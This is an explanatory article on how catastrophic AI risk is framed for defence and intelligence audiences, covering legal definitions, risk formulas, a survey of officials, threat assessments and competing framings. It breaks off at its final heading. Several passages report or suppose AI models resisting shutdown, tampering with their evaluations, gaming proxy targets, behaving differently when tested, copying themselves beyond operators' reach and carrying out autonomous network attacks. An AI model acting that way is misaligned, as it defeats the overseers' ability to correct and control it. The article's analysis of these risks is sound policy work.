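# How catastrophic AI risk is framed to governments and defence planners

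## What catastrophic AI risk means to a security audience

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes, or helps to cause, an event that seriously harms or sets back civilisation on a national or global scale. Existential risk, the extreme end of the same range, is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Over the past decade, researchers, AI companies and advocacy groups have brought both ideas to defence ministries, intelligence agencies and parliaments. Officials there already assess danger using methods they developed mostly for nuclear weapons, terrorists and hostile states. AI fits some of those methods well and others badly, and confusion over terms can undermine a briefing before anyone has looked at the evidence.

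### Catastrophic and existential risk in law

The United States defined global catastrophic and existential risk in law in December 2022, when Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of that year's defence authorisation act. The Act, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), a summary of the earlier Senate version, has the slightly stronger "harm, set back, or destroy". The enacted text omits "destroy", though an event that destroyed civilisation would also harm it.

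The Act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", with a lower bar that systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure is enough to meet. Congress's examples are pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies. AI falls under the last item but is not named.

Researchers usually mean something wider by "existential" than the statute does. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, counts several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global political order, as catastrophic, and treats existential risk as the subset that threatens humanity's long-term potential. If people survived but lost all say over their future to machines they could not switch off, that would be an existential catastrophe under Chin's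 definition but not under the statute's, because humanity would not be extinct. Defence officials tend to call a threat "existential" when it endangers the survival of one state. If a speaker gives such an audience a probability of "existential risk", listeners are likely to understand it in three different ways.

### Four ways AI can do the harm

*Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm, such as a criminal sending a ministry's staff a fake video of their director asking for passwords. In an *accident*, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits a pedestrian. In a *loss of control*, the operators cannot correct or stop a system that is acting against their intentions, such as a software agent with administrator rights that copies itself to outside servers before anyone can shut it down. Chin distinguishes sudden from gradual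 loss of control because they lead to harm in different ways.

*Structural risk* takes longer to explain, because it has no culprit and may involve no malfunction. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that analysts had been looking only at the last step before the harm, either a person misusing a system or a system failing. Their main example is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after being hit. If AI helps one state find the other's submarines and missile launchers, the other may feel pressed to escalate early in a crisis, even if its aims are purely defensive. The war that followed might use no AI at all. They compare this with the outbreak of war in 1914. On one interpretation, which historians still dispute, railway timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, and so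 helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted, even though the trains ran as designed.

Real cases can be hard to classify. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision software, which would make the death an ordinary accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to stop. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The death could therefore be called an accident, negligence or a structural failure. The choice of label also affects who is blamed. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong ("x-risk" is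 existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

### Framing

Framing means choosing how to describe a problem, what causes it and who should act, and a speaker does this before giving any evidence. For example, AI tools shorten the work of breaking into a computer network. A briefer could tell a minister, "Hostile states and criminals are using AI to break into our networks faster," or, "Our hospitals and power companies run software that AI can pick apart faster than they can repair it." Both statements can be true. The first presents attackers as the problem and leads to sanctions, prosecutions and limits on who may use the strongest models. The second leads the minister to think about repair budgets, security standards and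 the firms that have neglected both. More data on how fast AI-assisted intruders work would not settle which statement to use, because the data support both equally well.

The four kinds of risk imply frames of this sort. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that talk of misuse directs attention to a malicious person's motives and access, while talk of accidents directs it to an engineer's competence and caution. On the structural view, changing one person's behaviour would often do little to reduce the danger. The remedies are then rules and institutions that bind everyone, which between states means agreements with rivals.

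Beliefs about what AI is also shape how people judge its risks, though these beliefs often go unstated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short briefing booklet for policymakers, describes how people with three different sets of beliefs interpret the same facts about AI-assisted hacking. People who think AI is mostly hype find the concern overrated. Those who see AI as a powerful but normal technology expect defensive tools to spread over a couple of decades and keep the problem manageable. Those who expect superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than humans, foresee attacks beyond human control in the near future and want a revolutionary change in regulation. Calling AI a security problem is also a framing. Scholars use "securitization" to describe the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat to survival that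 justifies exceptional measures.

### How security planners reason about risk

Planners in national and homeland security commonly split risk into three factors:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, uses this formula in the booklet and develops it at length in a companion report, *Converging Risks* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for that report and the workshops behind it.

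The booklet uses "threat" to mean who acts and why. In the cyber example, the actors are states, criminals and others who already wanted to break in. AI speeds up each stage of their attacks, from surveying a target to writing code that exploits a flaw, and reduces the money and expertise they need.

Vulnerability means the ways a target can fail. The booklet lists two weaknesses: the complexity of systems that depend on digital networks, and people's readiness to trust a message tailored to them. AI lets an attacker exploit both at scale.

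Consequence is what follows when an attack succeeds, and it is seldom confined to one place. The NotPetya malware of 2017, for example, spread by itself across connected systems and did damage far beyond its original target. The booklet also describes the danger that a government may misread a limited intrusion during a tense period and escalate, which matters more to a defence ministry than to an insurer.

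The formula can also be used to calculate an expected loss. Threat becomes the probability of an attack in a given period, vulnerability the probability that defences fail if it comes, and consequence the size of the loss. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) illustrates vulnerability with the levees of New Orleans, where it is the chance that they fail under the load from a storm. An invented example shows why AI worries people who calculate risk this way. Suppose a power company faces a 20% chance of a serious attack this year, a 50% chance that such an attack gets through, and a loss of $100 million if it does. The expected loss is $10 million. If AI raises the chance of an attack to 40% and the chance that it gets through to 75%, the expected loss is $30 million. If AI also doubles the damage, the expected loss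 is $60 million, six times the original figure, though no single factor has more than doubled.

Because the factors that make up a risk are multiplied together, reducing any one of them reduces the total. *Converging Risks* gives the example of polio, where vaccination reduced the risk by making populations far less vulnerable, even though it did not eliminate the virus. Hotlines between nuclear powers similarly reduced the risk from misunderstandings in a crisis.

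The Federation of American Scientists calls the formula a heuristic and warns against treating it as a literal equation. The factors are not independent. Attackers adapt, so a company that hardens one network may divert them to another, and a spectacular successful attack encourages imitators.

### Where "threat" stops fitting

*Converging Risks* breaks threat down further, into intent multiplied by capability. This is sensible for a terrorist group, since a group with no wish to attack is no threat however well armed. But an AI accident involves no intent, so the formula puts the threat, and therefore the risk, at zero whatever the system can do. The formula handles structural risk little better. In the submarine example, each government would list the other as the threat, and neither would list what made the crisis dangerous.

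Part of the trouble is that "threat" has a broad official meaning as well as the narrow one. FEMA's *Definitions*, a page from the US federal emergency agency, quotes a 2010 Homeland Security lexicon that defines a threat as any "natural or manmade occurrence, individual, entity, or action" with the potential to do harm. That includes hurricanes and the asteroids in the 2022 Act. An emergency planner will therefore accept an AI accident as a threat, while a counter-terrorism analyst will ask who is behind it. Chin avoids the word, arguing that "threat modelling" implies a threat actor and some AI risks have none, and instead maps a path from hazard to event to consequence. A hazard is any potential source of harm, whether or not anyone intends it.

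"Hazard" describes accidents well but fits loss of control less well, because a hazard such as a storm does not study the defences against it. *Converging Risks* describes three ways a weakness in an AI system could, on the more alarmed view of the technology, turn into something like an adversary. First, developers train the system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as high marks from evaluators, and the system may learn to get the marks by other means. Second, it may come to recognise when it is being tested and behave accordingly. Finally, someone deploys it with credentials, tools and access to sensitive networks, because it is not much use without them. The vulnerability has then produced the threat, so these two terms of the formula are no longer distinct.

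There is disagreement about how seriously to take this. The Federation reported in May 2026 that models in controlled tests had in some cases resisted shutdown or tampered with the conditions of their own evaluation. It also reported critics' reply that many of these tests use artificial settings or explicit prompts that invite the behaviour, and that showing a model can do something does not show that it is likely to do so unprompted. People who regard AI as a normal technology see humans as the threat and AI as a tool that makes them more capable. A briefer can respect that disagreement and still say plainly whether they are describing the AI itself as the threat or as a tool, because a listener who hears "AI threat" will otherwise assume a human enemy, probably a foreign one.

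### Who is listening, and what they have to decide

Security officials do different jobs, and a briefing that serves one of them can be useless to the next.

Intelligence analysts decide what is likely, how confident to be, and what information to collect next. AI is hard for them to assess because outsiders can barely observe it. *Converging Risks* notes that states and firms may exaggerate their systems to deter rivals or attract investors, or hide them to keep an advantage. Analysts need observable signs that would differ depending on whether a claim about AI is true. The booklet proposes a few that governments could track, including how long AI systems can work unaided and how much AI research they carry out.

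Force planners choose the weapons, units and doctrine that a military will have years from now, including how far it will depend on AI. They already know the technology is unreliable, so warning them about that achieves little. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, who thought the US would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it was at a disadvantage because they were "operating at machine speed". A briefing for planners has to make the same kind of comparison, weighing the risk of fielding a system that fails against the risk of going without it.

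Procurement officials decide which systems to buy, on what terms and after which tests. Extinction probabilities don't help them write a contract, but they can act on a required test, a limit on what the system may access, or a clause on who may switch it off. The Federation found that defence organisations often measure success by how many AI systems they field or how quickly they field them, which rewards buying early and testing lightly. Contract terms can also become a matter of national policy, as in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the company's usage policies.

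Legislators control money, legal powers and reporting duties, and the 2022 Act shows what one legislature wanted to be told. The U.S. Code requires a report every ten years, and the first drew on an assessment by the research institute RAND. Each report must estimate risk over the next 30 years, give likelihood and consequence separately, and state the uncertainties. Congress also asked for very unlikely threats to be included, for explanations that a lay reader can follow, and for recommendations on new laws. The report goes to four committees, two of them the armed services committees. The Act names the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of NASA among the contributors. It does not name the Director of National Intelligence, though the organisers can add others.

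Ministers, or cabinet secretaries in the US, decide whether to act now, which department will lead and what else will have to wait. They cannot expect complete evidence before they decide. They risk locking in a poor policy if they act early and facing a situation they can no longer reverse if they wait. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary cited in *Converging Risks*, has argued that national security decision-makers should make their predictions explicit and also prepare for them to fail. So a minister needs to hear what would happen under the proposed policy if the briefer turned out to be wrong. *Converging Risks* also suggests asking whoever proposes the policy what evidence would change their mind and whether it will arrive in time to be used.

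## What defence and intelligence officials already believe

Much of what outsiders know about officials' views on AI risk comes from one survey and one annual report. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published a survey of 111 national security practitioners, most of whom saw a real chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The US intelligence agencies had published their Annual Threat Assessment six months earlier. When the agencies and their director told Congress about AI, they focused on competition with China, cyber attacks and the battlefield.

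### Who answered the survey

For *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) sent 350 survey invitations and received 111 completed questionnaires between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 16 of them through interviews. Respondents could claim $150 for answering more than 70 questions. Serving or former US government employees made up 87% of respondents, with a median of ten years' service. Of these, 47% had worked in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. Only 21%, or about 20 people, had worked in an intelligence agency, so the results reflect views in defence and diplomacy more than in intelligence.

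The Future of Life Institute, the campaigning non-profit behind *Converging Risks*, supported the survey and was a partner in the project, so sceptical listeners may wonder whether its money shaped the findings. The think tank's stated policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions. A briefer who cites the survey should mention the funding without waiting to be asked.

The team used a convenience sample, inviting people through professional networks and then asking them to suggest others. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that this may over-represent people who already consider AI an important policy issue. The sample does look skewed that way, since 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs. An official who rarely thinks about AI would probably not have received an invitation. In the foreword, the retired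 Air Force general Jack Shanahan and the think tank's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that they chose the sample size to avoid too much bias in either direction. But sample size can't prevent this bias, because recruiting more people through the same networks would make the figures more precise without making them more representative.

The survey has other limits. Every respondent was based in the United States, and all of them saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour the ones near the top. Few people answered the specialist sections: 42 on cybersecurity, 42 on nuclear weapons and 25 on chemical and biological weapons. The last answers came in before AI companies disclosed, later in July, that their models had broken into real systems during tests.

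The survey shows what an engaged and fairly senior part of the community thinks and where its members disagree, but not what share of American officials hold any particular view. Recruitment probably favoured people worried about AI, so a finding of low concern deserves somewhat more trust than a finding of high concern.

### Misuse first, and powerful AI soon

When asked for their top three AI threats to US national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries, such as making biological or cyber weapons with AI's help. Automated disinformation came second at 51%. Security weaknesses in AI systems and people gradually handing over decisions to AI tied for third at 39% each. Gradually handing over decisions is a slow form of loss of control that involves no hostile actor.

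The ranking changes when the question is about AI inside the armed forces. The top concern, which 62% put in their top three, was that AI would speed up operations beyond what commanders can follow. Nobody chose the option of having no concerns. But only 2% thought AI offered the military no significant opportunities, and 73% named cyber defence as one of the best.

Respondents also expect AI to improve quickly. In their written answers, they agreed almost universally that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." The median estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain, was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. Most thought that systems well beyond human level would follow within another ten years, though 20 people said they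 never would.

### Control, catastrophe and acceptable risk

The survey's respondents estimated the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and their median answer was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and they clustered towards the two ends. Few respondents held a view near the median, so a briefer who quotes it should also quote the range. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* web page wrongly states that 33% of respondents expected the event. The survey found that 87% gave it a probability of at least 10%.

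Respondents thought outright catastrophe much less likely than loss of control. Asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, 26% put the chance at 10% or more, and the Institute for Security and Technology adds that 40% put it at 5% or more. A majority put the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%. These estimates are lower even though they cover longer periods than the ten years in the question about control, so many respondents must think that people could lose control of an AI system without mass death following. They may have pictured a runaway software agent that does expensive but limited damage. A briefer who warns this audience of "loss of control" still has to explain how it would lead to catastrophe.

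Shanahan and Reiner's survey asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. They borrowed the idea from the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to judge whether the odds of an atomic explosion igniting the atmosphere were low enough to go ahead. Of the respondents, 35% set the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a figure.

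The team then compared each person's limit with the same person's estimate of the risk, and reported that 61% put the risk at or above what they would accept. The foreword wrongly describes this group as "a majority of respondents". It was about 34 of the 111 respondents, because only 56 gave usable answers to both questions. About 25 of the 34 chose a higher range for the risk than for their limit, and nine chose the same range for both. Someone who thought the risk was 2% and would accept 4% could easily be among those nine, since both figures may fall in one range. Even a random sample of 56 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. The finding shows that some people who work on national security think their country is running too high a risk, but not that most do.

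### Decisions that people want to keep

Agreement was strongest on nuclear weapons. Respondents chose which rules they would support to prevent escalation or large-scale harm:

| Proposed rule | Support |
|---|---|
| Humans make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI does not control nuclear command systems on its own | 89% |
| AI does not start military action that could lead to escalation between states | 70% |
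| AI does not conduct cyber operations on its own | 67% |
| AI does not escalate a military operation on its own | 65% |
| AI does not use lethal force without human authorisation | 56% |
| Limits on AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support for a ban on unauthorised lethal force is surprisingly low, given that fully autonomous lethal weapons ranked second among respondents' concerns about military AI. Some who worry about such weapons apparently do not want to rule them out.

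The 42 people who answered the nuclear section were less united about AI that informs the decision without making it. Half were concerned about bringing AI into nuclear command, control and communications, the network that carries warnings to leaders and orders to forces, while 21% were positive and the rest were neutral or mixed. Their main fears were that AI would give a false or ambiguous warning and that people short of time would trust it too much. For each of these fears, 62% placed it in their top three. In written answers, they feared an accidental nuclear war more than a deliberate attack.

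### What the agencies publish

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares the US intelligence agencies' March 2026 assessment with the previous two. In 2024 the agencies wrote about possible new chemical weapons, faked content and AI surveillance by authoritarian governments. In 2025 they focused more on Russia's use of AI on the battlefield and China's plan to become the leading AI power by 2030. The 2026 edition gives AI much more prominence. The agencies call it a "defining technology for the 21st century", name China as the most capable competitor, and note that AI has already influenced targeting in recent conflicts. Defense One observes that they treat AI less as a separate threat than as something that shapes all the others.

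According to Defense One, the assessment also warns that AI's autonomy in warfare brings dangers that people must carefully engineer against before they deploy such systems widely. This is a concern about accidents and control, but a procurement official could read it as ordinary advice to test equipment before buying it.

Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, went further when she presented the assessment to the Senate Intelligence Committee on 18 March. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), she called it critical that humans stay in control of AI and of "machines that may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". She described the machines themselves as the threat, with no foreign government or criminal behind them. She also said that the widespread adoption of AI "poses serious risks". The prepared text, which her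 office published in *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026), has only "risks" and introduces them with a clause about China overtaking the United States. She dropped that clause when she spoke, so the risks no longer seemed an afterthought to the rivalry with China.

Gabbard introduced many of her judgements that day with "The IC assesses", meaning the intelligence community, but she did not introduce the sentence about machines that way. That sentence is about what the country ought to ensure. She gave no probability that control would fail, no date and no example of a system that might escape it. She did tell the senators that she was conveying the community's assessment and not her own opinions, and *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (2026) has the same disclaimer for the House committee the next day. A briefer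 can fairly cite her statement to show that machines acting against American interests are now a subject of official testimony, but not to show that the agencies think this is likely.

Gabbard's one concrete example was of misuse. In August 2025, she said, "cyber actors" used an AI tool to extort money from governments, hospitals, emergency services and religious institutions. She did not attribute the operation to any country in either version of her statement, though Defense One calls it Chinese.

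Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI in disinformation or election interference in the assessment or at the Senate hearing. Two years earlier, Gabbard's predecessor and other senior officials had discussed both at the equivalent hearing. Disinformation was the second most common choice among the survey's respondents, so the omission is poor evidence that officials have stopped worrying about it. Defense One connects the change to politics, noting that the Trump administration and the Republican party had spent those two years dismantling government and university efforts against misinformation.

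### Why private estimates and published judgements differ

Part of the difference probably comes from the survey's sample, since people who work on AI risk are likely to rate it higher than colleagues who do not. But an official could also give a high estimate of the risk in a confidential survey and then approve a cautious published text without changing their mind.

One reason is that the assessment represents the whole intelligence community, so its wording has to be acceptable to agencies that may disagree. For example, analysts at one agency might put the chance of losing control of AI at 15% and those at another at 75%, the two ends of the middle half of survey responses. Both could accept a sentence stating that AI poses serious risks, but they could not agree on a number. Survey respondents did not have to agree, so their differences stayed visible.

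The assessment and the survey also cover different periods. *2026 Annual Threat Assessment Released*, from the commentary site Liberty Nation News, quotes the assessment as covering threats "primarily during the next year". The survey asked about the next ten years and the period to 2050. A 33% chance of losing control within ten years, spread evenly, is about a 4% chance in any single year, because a 96% chance of safety repeated over ten years leaves about 67%. Anyone who expects the danger to come with human-level AI in 2032 would put the chance for the coming year lower still. An official could therefore believe in the 33% risk and reasonably leave it out of a one-year assessment.

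The agencies do look further ahead when they have something to count. Gabbard told the senators that the number of missiles able to threaten the US homeland would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. Missiles need factories, test ranges and launchers, which analysts can watch. Nobody has an equivalent way to watch for an AI system that will refuse correction. The survey's respondents were evenly divided on whether reliable warning signs would come before AGI, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Survey respondents can answer on a hunch, but an intelligence agency is expected to explain the basis for its judgements.

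Mandates also shape what these assessments cover. Gabbard said that the assessment followed the priorities of the president's National Security Strategy, starting with threats to the homeland. American intelligence agencies exist mainly to watch foreigners, but American companies build many of the most advanced AI systems, so an accident at one of them could be catastrophic without being any intelligence agency's responsibility. The Department of Homeland Security writes a separate Homeland Threat Assessment, but according to Liberty Nation News, the edition current at the start of 2026 focused heavily on domestic violent extremists. Another report, required by the 2022 Act, covers catastrophic risk over 30 years.

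Finally, the public version of an assessment may be vague about things the agencies know well. The National Interest (2026) praised the 2026 edition as sharper than the administration's recent strategy documents, but complained that it hedged on the most pressing threats, including specific cyber operations under way against the United States. If the agencies are vague in public even about those threats, the lack of detail on AI does not show that they are unconcerned about it.

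### What to skip and what to argue

The survey's respondents already believed that AI is important, that it is improving quickly and that adversaries will misuse it, and Gabbard told the Senate much the same. A briefer does not need to persuade this audience of these points, or explain at length why a machine should not launch nuclear weapons. According to Shanahan and Reiner, US policy already keeps AI out of launch decisions but allows it in the sensing, warning and decision-support systems around them. Briefing time is better spent on what happens when one of those systems gives a president a false warning, and how anyone would discover the error in time.

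A briefing for these officials does need to argue how likely loss of control is and what control means. Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section, 48% said that operators' ability to regain control of an AI that exceeded its limits would depend entirely on how they had set it up. None was highly confident that operators could regain control. For that audience, an account of which permissions the system had, who could revoke them and how quickly would be more persuasive than a general warning about rogue AI.

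Starting a briefing with AGI is risky. Most respondents were willing to estimate when it would arrive, but some rejected the idea altogether. "I don't think AGI/ASI are useful constructs to inform policy," one wrote, using ASI for artificial superintelligence. Others suspected companies of shifting the definitions to attract investment. A briefer can avoid this argument by describing what a system can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help, instead of calling it AGI.

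Respondents were also divided on how fast to go, with 38% wanting a balance between speed and safety, 32% leaning towards safety and 29% towards speed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe this as a slight tilt towards caution, but the difference is three or four people. Most respondents (61%) wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed, yet the group as a whole rated international coordination the least effective of the safeguards it considered. Someone proposing a treaty to these officials should expect sympathy for the aim and hard questions about verification.

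More respondents rated independent testing an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk than any other measure. The survey report puts the share at 74% in one place and 79% in another. Respondents also complained that the government cannot check what AI companies claim about their products. Officials who think AI is mostly hype want tests that expose the hype, while those who fear it want tests that find dangerous abilities before deployment, so both can support the same testing budget without agreeing about AI.

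## Choosing among the main framings

A briefer who only wants a testing budget doesn't need officials to agree on what AI is. Most briefings ask for something more specific, so the briefer has to say what causes the danger. Governments mostly hear six answers: a race with a rival state, misuse by hostile actors, loss of control, unreliable systems in military use, danger to strategic stability, and the view that AI is a normal technology whose dangers others overstate. A briefer can combine some of these, but they lead to different policies and need different evidence.

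### A test result that fits all six

In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produced a finding that a speaker could use for any of the six framings. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished it, and the next best model averaged 16 steps.

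AISI had told the model to attack and given it access to the network, which had no active defenders. The test did not penalise the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended business networks once it has access, but that the test did not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* followed in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from three for the earlier version. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would still produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour more than one time in ten. The newer version also finished a second simulation that the earlier one had failed, which strengthens the case that it had improved.

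### A race with a rival state

In the race framing, the harm comes from a rival that gets powerful AI first, or that becomes careless while trying to. Bill Drexel makes this case in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He argues that the stakes of the contest between the United States and China go beyond military and economic advantage to include the norms of warfare, the power of states, bioethics and catastrophic risk.

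The usual remedies proposed under the race framing are more computing power for government, faster adoption and closer ties with AI companies. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, calls for an "AI Factory for Defense Science", where AI agents would search for military breakthroughs on a large scale. It considers it a reasonable guess that adversaries are already using supercomputers this way, or soon will, to produce and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs a week. It also warns that a lack of public discoveries should not reassure anyone, since other countries would keep them secret. That warning is sensible up to a point, but it means that the race framing gains support whether or not China announces a discovery.

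A briefer needs evidence of what the rival has, how fast it is catching up, and whether it would behave differently if the United States slowed down. Totals for American spending do not provide this evidence. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a later CNAS report (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), puts US private investment in AI in 2024 at $109.1 billion, almost 12 times China's. That gap is evidence of an American lead, but it does not show how long the lead will last.

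Egan and colleagues use the AI race to argue for precautions. They open with the Trump administration's "pro-innovation" policy and argue that American leadership depends on managing risk, because an AI disaster could turn the public against the technology, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. This argument could persuade an administration that dislikes regulation to consider incident planning. But it justifies safety as a way to stay ahead, so a precaution that made the United States lose its lead would be hard to defend on the same grounds. Critics add that describing AI development as a race can accelerate it.

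### Misuse by hostile actors

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that he believed AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. The argument is that AI reduces the skill, money and time an attack requires, so more people can carry one out. Generous and colleagues accept this mechanism, but in November 2025 they saw no sign that AI yet enabled individuals or small groups to seriously threaten the survival of society or the nation.

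This framing leads to safeguards inside the models, limits on access, counter-proliferation work and stockpiles of countermeasures. Generous and colleagues find none of these satisfactory. Users can often get round a model's safeguards, openly available models are not far behind the best commercial ones, and the US government cannot control what other countries release. Governments have also been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never arrive.

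To support the misuse framing, a briefer needs to compare what the same people can do with and without AI. A model that answers virology questions well may add little for someone who has textbooks but cannot handle a culture. The briefer also has to show that someone with the motive can obtain the model. Officials may not ask for either kind of evidence because they need little persuading about misuse, the threat they chose most often in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey. The framing also assumes that the AI does what its user wants.

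### Loss of control

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, identifies a hostile user as the main driver of misuse and the AI itself as the main driver of misalignment, where a system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.

Generous and colleagues examine what such an adversary would mean for nuclear planners. Deterrence works on someone who can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change course to avoid punishment. A capable AI that had escaped its operators would probably not have the same incentives. They argue that sanctions, legal liability and even military force might lose their effect once the AI could copy itself, manipulate information and secure its own computing power. Current defence doctrine deals with human enemies and has no strategy for an escaped AI.

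The argument is strongest on retaliation, because a government cannot credibly threaten to destroy a program with copies on thousands of other people's servers. It is weaker on motive, because Generous and colleagues describe the AI as self-preserving, which means it has something to lose. They also leave out deterrence by denial, which means making an attack likely to fail rather than threatening punishment. Well-guarded passwords and data centres would obstruct an AI whatever it wanted. Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project is a separate idea, because it is meant to deter people.

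Generous and colleagues concede that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term, but they want to prepare for one. They propose monitoring, including an isolated computer for studying rogue AI in realistic conditions, and response teams with resources already in place. Developers now train AI on the methods that defenders use to detect malicious behaviour. Generous and colleagues compare this to handing an enemy the war plans, so they also want more secrecy.

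A speaker who uses this framing has to show that a system would act against its operators unprompted, that it could obtain the access and computing power it needed, and that nobody could stop it in time. Generous and colleagues cite studies of deception, persuasion and self-replication, but these mostly show the abilities one at a time. The break-ins that AI companies disclosed in July 2026 are stronger evidence because the models reached real systems during tests, but they don't show that nobody could stop such a model. The argument has so many steps that a listener who doubts one may dismiss all of it.

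### Unreliable systems in military use

An AI system can also cause a military disaster by being wrong when a commander trusts it. In *National Security & Defense*, a talk to AI safety and policy specialists in Washington, Steve Kelly (2025) warned that people will rely on AI's analysis more and more until their own ability to reason and decide declines. He was especially worried about China, whose leaders have complained that some of their commanders cannot judge situations or make operational decisions. He wondered whether Xi Jinping might trust AI more than his generals when tensions rose, though he acknowledged that this would contradict China's public doctrine.

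CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer by Drexel and Caleb Withers, lists several ways people and machines fail together. One is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer over other evidence. Another is the "lumberjack effect", in which heavier automation makes the eventual failure worse, as a taller tree falls harder. Improving the machine may therefore not be enough, because crews learn not to check a targeting aid that is almost always right.

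The remedies are testing under field conditions, training, contract terms, and rules such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. The Federation of American Scientists adds that a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can exercise judgement. The evidence to ask for is a comparison of error rates between crews with the machine and crews without it. In missile defence the comparison may favour using the machine, because people react too slowly.

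This is the easiest framing to turn into a procurement rule, and for the same reason officials may treat it as routine quality control. It also leaves out systems that work as designed but still make war more likely.

### Danger to strategic stability

The submarine-tracking software that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described could do that by making each side fear for its ability to retaliate. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) divides structural risks like this into those that start in existing structures, those that start in AI systems, and feedback loops. All three could occur at sea if rivalry pushed two navies to field tracking software early, the software made submarines easier to find, and the resulting fear fed the rivalry.

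Generous and colleagues add the problem of tracing an attack. An aggressor is less likely to strike if it expects to be caught, and satellites and nuclear forensics make it hard to hide the source of a nuclear attack. But AI might help someone build untraceable cyber or biological weapons. It is also unclear how a government would respond to a strike on its data centres, or whether an AI company's scientists would be lawful targets if the armed forces used their models. If a lead of a few months brought a large military advantage, the trailing side might attack the other's AI infrastructure.

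To address these dangers, rivals need to agree on measures such as norms about attacks on data centres and exchanges of information about AI in nuclear command. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey summary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that 76% of the 42 nuclear and weapons specialists surveyed expected AI to affect nuclear deterrence or strategic stability, and that 72% wanted confidence-building measures of this kind.

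There have been no recorded AI-driven nuclear crises to study, so Kilian proposes scenarios, simulations and other foresight methods. A briefer should also look for evidence of what rival leaders believe, since a government that wrongly thinks its submarines can be detected may act as rashly as one whose submarines really can be. But an explanation based on incentives is hard to disprove, and it leaves an official with nobody to blame and no single thing to fix. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concentrates on misuse and misalignment partly because structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which an AI developer cannot easily provide. A minister who runs only one department may also feel unable to provide them.

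### A normal technology

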